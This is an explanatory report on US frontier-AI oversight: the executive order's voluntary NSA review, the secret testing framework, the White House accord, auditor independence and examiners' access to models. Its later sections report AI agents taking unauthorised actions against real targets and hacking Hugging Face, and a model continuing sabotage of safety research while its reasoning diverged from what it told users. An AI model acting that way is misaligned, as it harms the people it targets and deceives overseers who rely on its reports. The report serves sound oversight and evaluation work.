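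The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump delayed signing after companies and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

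The order sets out the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
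4. The developer and the government work together to choose these partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't specify how long those partners should have the model before the public gets it. It also bases coverage on hacking ability alone, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't be covered.

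A separate clause says nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the order as a legal basis for licensing, but Congress can still pass a licensing law. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those powers, export control, against Fable 5.

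The order also adopts some of Castro's advice on cyber defence. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also aims to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

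The research service also sees three ways the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model: its developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the problem. The leading companies have at least welcomed the order in public. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called it an important step. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release* (Dent, 2026).

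### The secret framework

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline. The White House announced this on August 3 without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a start date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the government wouldn't publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked why.

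Some secrecy is defensible, because a developer that knows the exact test can train a model to do badly on it, and a published list of tests might give attackers ideas. De Mooy accepts that some details should stay classified. But she points out that under export rules, the government has long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them.

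She proposes five questions about the framework that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer, but few of them can be answered from the order itself.

| Question | What the order says | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA director decides, using a classified test | Published categories of capability and standard of evidence |
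| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days of access; nothing on extensions | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by the developer and the government together | Published criteria for eligibility |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No appeal, and no legally enforceable rights | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
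| What will the public learn? | No duty to report | Yearly figures on reviews and their results, and prompt notice of any restriction |

According to a leak reported by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the framework would exempt open models. This would spare small developers a burden, but the voluntary system would also miss some of the models that Castro says would escape a compulsory one.

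Secrecy about the review framework has also given large firms an advantage. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from its preview, so they had to decide whether to take part in a process they hadn't seen. In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

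Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, because a company can feel bound by a review that no law requires. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the AI firm EdgeRunner, told TechTarget that customers often come to expect participation in voluntary schemes, especially from suppliers to government and critical infrastructure. If a bank asks vendors whether their models have been through federal review, a developer that declined it may lose the sale. A developer may also fear that if it declines, it could lose government contracts or face an export-control order like the one against Fable 5.

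De Mooy thinks companies have probably concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and cites OpenAI's two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. The rollout gives this some support, but OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution. Better evidence would come from a developer that refused a review, whether it then lost contracts, faced an order, or suffered no consequences, but the secrecy makes such cases hard to find.

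If the review is binding in practice, it has several of the faults that Castro sees in licensing and gives developers fewer protections. A licence applicant can usually demand a decision, read the reasons for it and appeal. Castro worried that the government might use contracts to impose conditions on developers without a formal licensing law. Opponents of mandatory approval therefore have as much reason as its supporters to want the criteria published.

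### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board would oversee all of this work.

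The accord gives the auditor a narrow task. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, which asks the auditor to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could therefore approve weak controls that work as the company designed them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The four commitments also don't include publishing the auditor's report or delaying a model until the company has fixed the problems.

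Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but probably not one that openly abandoned the accord. The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A bill that did so would make audits compulsory, though it would be milder than the FRONTIER Act.

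Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be around February 1, 2027.

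The accord got some deadlines only on December 3, when administration officials met the companies. According to the White House account reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have until December 31 to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By January 31 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date, but the public can at least check in January whether each company has named its auditors.

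## Who chooses and pays the examiner

Each company that signed the White House accord will pick its own outside auditor. Critics of private auditing think this compromises the audits from the start, and some doubt that any auditor can be independent of the company it examines. Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein expressed the same doubt about accountants in 1997. They thought it was psychologically impossible for people to stay impartial once they were deeply involved in a client's interests.

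When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, even an auditor that isn't corrupt has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer brings its auditor $1 million a year in profit, and the auditor expects to keep the work for five years. If an honest but harsh report makes the auditor 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, that report costs it about $2 million in expected profit. The auditor can avoid that loss by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on close calls. Developers that want an easy audit will also seek out lenient firms, so those firms grow.

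A penalty can cancel out the $2 million reward for a false report, but it has to be large. If an inspector rechecks one audit in five and always recognises a false report, the auditor must stand to lose more than $10 million for honesty to be more profitable. A small evaluation firm may not have that much. If the developer no longer chooses the auditor, the reward disappears and a much smaller penalty is enough.

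### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested this idea with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules included some safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors probably weren't taking them.

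The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
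4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors in the old system reported many dirty plants as clean. For one air pollutant, they reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

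The new system cut those false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked in both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where it had the new terms. This is strong evidence that auditors can be independent. The firms became more honest when the plant no longer chose and paid them and somebody checked their work, without needing better people or different values.

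The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator mostly reserved closures and power cuts for plants far over the limit, so a factory slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report.

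The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

The regulator kept the study's main ideas. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's guidelines have required random assignment of auditors since 2015. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee. India's national government issued its own rules on August 29, 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says that these rules provide for random assignment, but that their success will depend partly on auditors'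 capacity and independence. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could still damage auditors' credibility.

### What AI regulators could copy

Congress could have a public body assign auditors to AI developers, set the fee in advance and pay it from a common fund. A second team could repeat part of each audit. These measures aren't specific to factories, but AI audits differ from factory audits in three important ways.

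Frontier AI has far fewer companies than Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. There are about five frontier developers and not many more qualified evaluators. If only three firms can audit a developer, it will get each of them about a third of the time, and it can stay on good terms with all three. Random assignment would still stop the developer from rewarding a lenient firm with the next audit, but not from offering the firm other work or hiring its staff.

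Having few auditors may also help, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think recent American experience shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they must first learn a complicated business. That would suit AI developers, whose internal systems may take an outsider months to understand.

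AI audits are also harder to recheck than tests of a factory's wastewater, where the law sets a number for pollution and two honest laboratories should get similar results. Honest teams can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so a recheck could cover the factual parts of an audit, such as whether test results are reproducible and whether the auditor read the logs it claimed to have read. Paying auditors for agreement on matters of judgement would be a mistake, because it would give them a reason to guess the other team's opinion instead of giving their own.

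The last difference is that the dirtiest factories in Gujarat risked being shut down, whereas an AI developer might face no penalty after a bad audit.

### Company accounts before and after 2002

The United States reformed auditing in 2002 but still let companies pay their own auditors. Before then, accountants largely oversaw themselves, and the big firms reviewed one another's work.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could afford to lose Enron, but the partners who ran the account had much more at stake. When Carl Bass, an Andersen expert on accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it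 had overstated its profits for years. A month later, the rival firm Deloitte announced a favourable review of Andersen.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Like FINRA, the PCAOB is a private nonprofit that the SEC supervises. It sets auditing standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or ban auditors. Listed companies must pay a fee to fund it. The law also stopped auditors from selling most consulting to companies they audit, and it transferred the power to hire auditors from a company's executives to its independent directors.

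The company still pays its auditor and can replace it. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen told Congress companies should have to change auditors periodically. The law required only the partner in charge to rotate. When the PCAOB considered requiring companies to change audit firms a decade later, the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule.

The inspections seem to have helped. Some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't, all of them auditing foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses and warned that a client might fail. The two groups of countries differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Audits are also still often unreliable.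 In 2023 the board's inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower.

The accounting reforms suggest that inspecting AI auditors is worthwhile even if Congress lets developers keep choosing them. Licensing auditors without inspecting them does much less, because a firm can meet every condition when it applies and become lenient afterwards.

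### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Having government officials do the review instead would not necessarily keep the company out of it. The Boeing 737 MAX had to pass a mandatory government review, but Boeing's own employees did much of that review on the government's behalf.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Congress lets the FAA delegate parts of this work to manufacturers, because the agency has never had enough engineers to do it all. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and around 45 FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing selected these employees, paid them and decided on their promotions. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

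Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. In 2016 Boeing extended it to work at lower speeds, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

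Delegation wasn't the only cause, and FAA engineers might have missed the flaw too. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in 2020 that the delegation system was sound. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they had felt potential undue pressure in their certification work. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who do this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

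An AI reviewer could end up in the same position. An understaffed NSA facing a 30-day deadline would be tempted to accept the developer's own tests or borrow the developer's engineers. The government has already outsourced some testing. Scale AI announced that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had chosen it as its first independent evaluator, with the government helping to create the tests and outside firms running them. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta later bought 49% of the company. A law that requires government review should therefore specify which judgements officials must make themselves.

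### How AI evaluators get paid now

Some evaluators, such as METR, take no payment from developers for their evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give METR access to models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

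Evaluators funded by donations still need developers' cooperation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new auditing laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and developers. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

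METR has still criticised developers. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that a risk report by Anthropic didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic kept talking to METR afterwards and was discussing an embedded evaluation with it this autumn. This shows that a harsh report needn't end the relationship, though one case can't prove that evaluators are free to be harsh.

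Other evaluators work for a fee. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's policy. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing, never ties payment to the result, and reviews drafts only to protect confidential or risky information. This policy keeps the result from affecting payment under the current contract, but an auditor may be more worried about getting the next one.

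Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will embed staff to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic said that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", but that the work was too urgent to wait. Accenture isn't an ideal choice, because it also has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. It profits from Claude's success, so it is less well placed to criticise Anthropic.

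On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last about six weeks. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The narrow scope is more worrying, because an evaluator can report everything it finds and still give a misleading picture if the company decides where it looks. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, but for now it has an agreement to examine one large training run.

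The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A company that might receive such an offer from its client isn't a good choice of auditor, even if its staff are honest.

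Under most state and federal proposals, the developer would still hire the auditor. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says the Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed firm, but they could still choose the most lenient one.

### Comparing the remedies

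Random assignment is the most direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. But it could give a developer an auditor that lacks the right skills or works for a competitor. To reduce these risks, the assigning body could draw only from firms with the right expertise and let developers object to specific conflicts of interest. It shouldn't let developers reject an auditor without giving a reason, because they would reject the strict ones.

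**Pooled fees** stop a developer from threatening an auditor's income. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run the pool, with advice from industry and civil society. Pooling works best when auditors are also assigned, because lenient firms would still get more of the work if developers could choose their auditors. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

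**Bans on other business** with audit clients would address cases like Andersen's consulting for Enron. They cost little and are fairly easy to write, and Congress could extend them to owning shares in a client or negotiating a sale to it. But few organisations understand frontier models, and many of them already do other work for developers, so a strict ban might disqualify half of them in its first year. Congress could phase the ban in and require auditors to disclose all their dealings with developers in the meantime.

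**Liability** makes an auditor pay for a careless opinion. As with developers, it deters less once the damage exceeds what the auditor owns, and a small evaluator owns very little. Compulsory insurance would help too, since an insurer would have its own reasons to check the auditor's methods. But unlimited liability might lead auditors to qualify their reports so heavily that they become useless. It makes more sense to hold auditors liable for negligence than for every danger they fail to find.

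The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, which would need accreditation against minimum standards. Industry fees would pay for audits, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to developers. This is close to the Gujarat system, and Congress could add the missing part by having a second team repeat a sample of each auditor's work.

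The weak point is that the fees would be "opt-in". A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could stop taking part, so auditors would again have a reason to keep developers happy. A compulsory fee like the PCAOB's would solve this, but it would need more votes in Congress.

| Arrangement | Who picks the examiner | Who pays | What a developer can do after a harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluations | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors; the developer supplies access and free use of models | Withhold the next model |
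| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | End the contract, or give Accenture less of its other business |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Hire another auditor |
| FRONTIER Act assessments | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | Hire another licensed firm |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry, through opt-in fees | Leave the scheme |
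| CAISI's testing | The developer agrees to be tested | Taxpayers | Leave the agreement |

These remedies do little if the audit covers the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

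### Government reviewers depend on companies too

Officials don't lose their salaries when they criticise a developer. But CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model from CAISI, just as it can from METR. CAISI can't get an unreleased model from anyone else. A legal duty to provide access would remove this form of dependence almost entirely, even if the government had no power to block a model.

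Even if access were compulsory, a government tester who hopes to earn several times as much at OpenAI might hesitate to embarrass the company. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, later went to work for Anthropic. There is no public sign that she favoured Anthropic while in government. Such moves can spread useful knowledge, but an outsider can't easily tell when the prospect of a job has softened a report.

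Accounting provides a clearer example of the danger. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the PCAOB, the board that inspects its audits, and used confidential information to learn which audits would be inspected. KPMG staff then revised some of the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on training exams. An AI developer could misuse advance knowledge of the government's secret tests in the same way.

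Federal law bars former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can usually go straight to work for a company they oversaw. Congress could make lead reviewers wait a year or two before joining a developer they had reviewed. A longer ban would make it even harder to recruit people who can earn far more elsewhere, unless the government paid them more. The same rule should apply to private auditors, who can be just as interested in taking a job with a client.

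Political appointees pose a different problem, because a company may be able to win over the testers' superiors without influencing the testers. House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. AI testers could face similar pressure, given the uneven treatment of Fable 5 and CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House.

Putting the work in a separate body only partly protects it from political influence. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, a few months after President Biden took office, and his successor left at the SEC's request in 2025, a few months after President Trump returned to office. The clearinghouse memo favors private auditors partly because, it says, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and whoever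 controlled it could influence which auditors were accredited and which developers they examined.

Secrecy makes political influence harder to detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public can't find out who evaluates models under the White House framework. Without the evaluators' names, nobody outside government can check whether they used to work for the developer or one of its rivals. Congress could require the reviewing agency to publish its reviewers' conflicts of interest. It could also have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, arrange for a second team to repeat a random sample of reviews.

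## What auditors and governments are allowed to see

An examiner with no conflicts of interest can still miss a danger if it can't see the evidence. Gottheimer objects that private auditors lack security clearances, but that concerns only government secrets, and AI companies' secrets matter more for some of the worst dangers.

### State secrets and company secrets

Governments have classified information about weapons and cyber threats, such as which steps in building a weapon most people who try fail at, or which systems a foreign intelligence service can already break into. An American needs two things to see it: a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a job that requires that particular information.

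Outsiders need a developer's consent or a legal right to see its confidential material. This includes a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), its training data, its reasoning records (the text in which it works through a problem before it answers) and the developer's reports of internal incidents.

Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a difficult step in making a weapon, and the model refuses. The developer then supplies a version that doesn't refuse, and it writes three confident pages. Someone has to judge whether they are correct and go beyond what a university library has. If the true answer is classified, a tester without security clearance may mistake a wrong answer for a dangerous one, or miss one correct sentence that would save a weapons programme two years.

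How much state secrets matter depends on the danger. They matter most for nuclear weapons, because US law treats much of the design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. They probably matter less for biological weapons, since scientists publish most of the relevant research and uncleared biologists can judge much of it. Testers can measure hacking ability by having the model attack a simulated network, although intelligence about foreign hackers would show whether the model gives them anything new. For loss of control, the company holds nearly all the useful evidence. Gottheimer's case is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for loss of control, which his bill doesn't cover.

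Even nuclear weapons secrets aren't limited to civil servants. Private contractors run the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, and their employees design US warheads.

### What each level of access adds

With ordinary access, an examiner uses the model as any customer would. This is a fair test of the product and requires no permission after release. But if the model refuses a request, the examiner learns little about what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards or stole the weights.

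Examiners can see a model's underlying ability by testing a version with its safeguards switched off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that UK AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 used configurations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that customers couldn't buy. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, which shows the risk of sharing such versions. A law that gives more examiners this kind of access should also set security standards for their laboratories.

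Reasoning records can expose deception that the finished work conceals. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos Preview as a research agent inside an AI company. In some tests, the examiners gave the model a work history in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning didn't match what it told the user. The figure for Opus 4.6 and another older model was 5–8%. The examiners couldn't have measured this mismatch from the models' answers alone.

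An examiner with access to a model's internals can study its computations for signs that it recognises a test, or retrain a copy to see whether it has been hiding an ability. This is the access developers are most reluctant to give, because anyone who copies the weights has the whole product. Examiners don't need the developer's permission to get this access to an open-weight model. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one such model, China's Kimi K3, in July.

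Company records and staff show what happened outside the tests. Incident logs may reveal behaviour that no tester thought to look for, and employees can explain how the logs were selected and what is missing from them. The higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose depend heavily on this access.

### What examiners have obtained so far

| Examination | Access | Duration | Main limits | What the public got |
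|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under its agreements | Unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards; classified testing | Continuing agreements; CAISI rarely discloses the length of a test | Developers take part voluntarily; the focus is national security | Results of a few evaluations |
| UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | A pre-release version and its reasoning | Not in UK AISI's summary | A limited set of scenarios, which the model could tell from real use when asked | A summary and a full report in April 2026 |
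| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra | A pre-release version with hacking filters off | Not in UK AISI's summary | Simulated attacks only | Findings on September 28, 2026 |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 full transcripts, over 70,000 agent messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers | Six days on site | OpenAI set the dates and could redact; no use of the main model | A 91-page report on August 26, 2026 |

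CAISI's agreements come closest to combining both kinds of secret. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the deals with those three companies provide for testing in classified environments. Officials can therefore use questions they couldn't put to a model on a company's ordinary servers. But the terms can change with the administration. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the government renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Few of CAISI's evaluations are public. Those that are include joint tests with UK AISI of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from late 2024.

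UK AISI publishes much more. Its posts include a separate study of Mythos Preview's hacking ability and early lessons from attacking AI companies' internal monitoring systems. For UK AISI's tests of Astra, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). UK AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It published this finding more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, too late for the first customers to take it into account.

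UK AISI also depends on companies' goodwill. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before the model's September launch, although similar American organisations got access. UK officials worried about growing protectionism among American developers. Anthropic hadn't explained its decision when ITPro published. It may have been cautious because Washington had temporarily barred foreign users from two of its models in June, but that is a guess.

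### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives the most detailed public account of what a private examiner can get from a company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work, which two METR employees and a Redwood researcher carried out. OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the three back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data.

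The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. To check whether this set was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A law could require the same kind of check in any audit that depends on records the company selects.

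The investigators' access still had serious gaps. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't use. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but couldn't rerun them under different conditions to see whether they would do it again. They also had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR reports that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

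OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that the report didn't note, and it stated that there were none. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

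OpenAI decided which dates *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* would cover. One reader argued in a comment under the report on the forum LessWrong that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". That goes too far, because the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, including the number of agents involved. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day as the report, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and METR had neither seen that account beforehand nor checked its claims.

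None of this work required a security clearance. But in the best-known case so far of AI agents acting outside their developer's control, the investigators lacked access to company secrets.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About a month after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

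On October 8 the three researchers gave their side in public. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor how AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access.

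OpenAI says that it dismissed all three for mishandling sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

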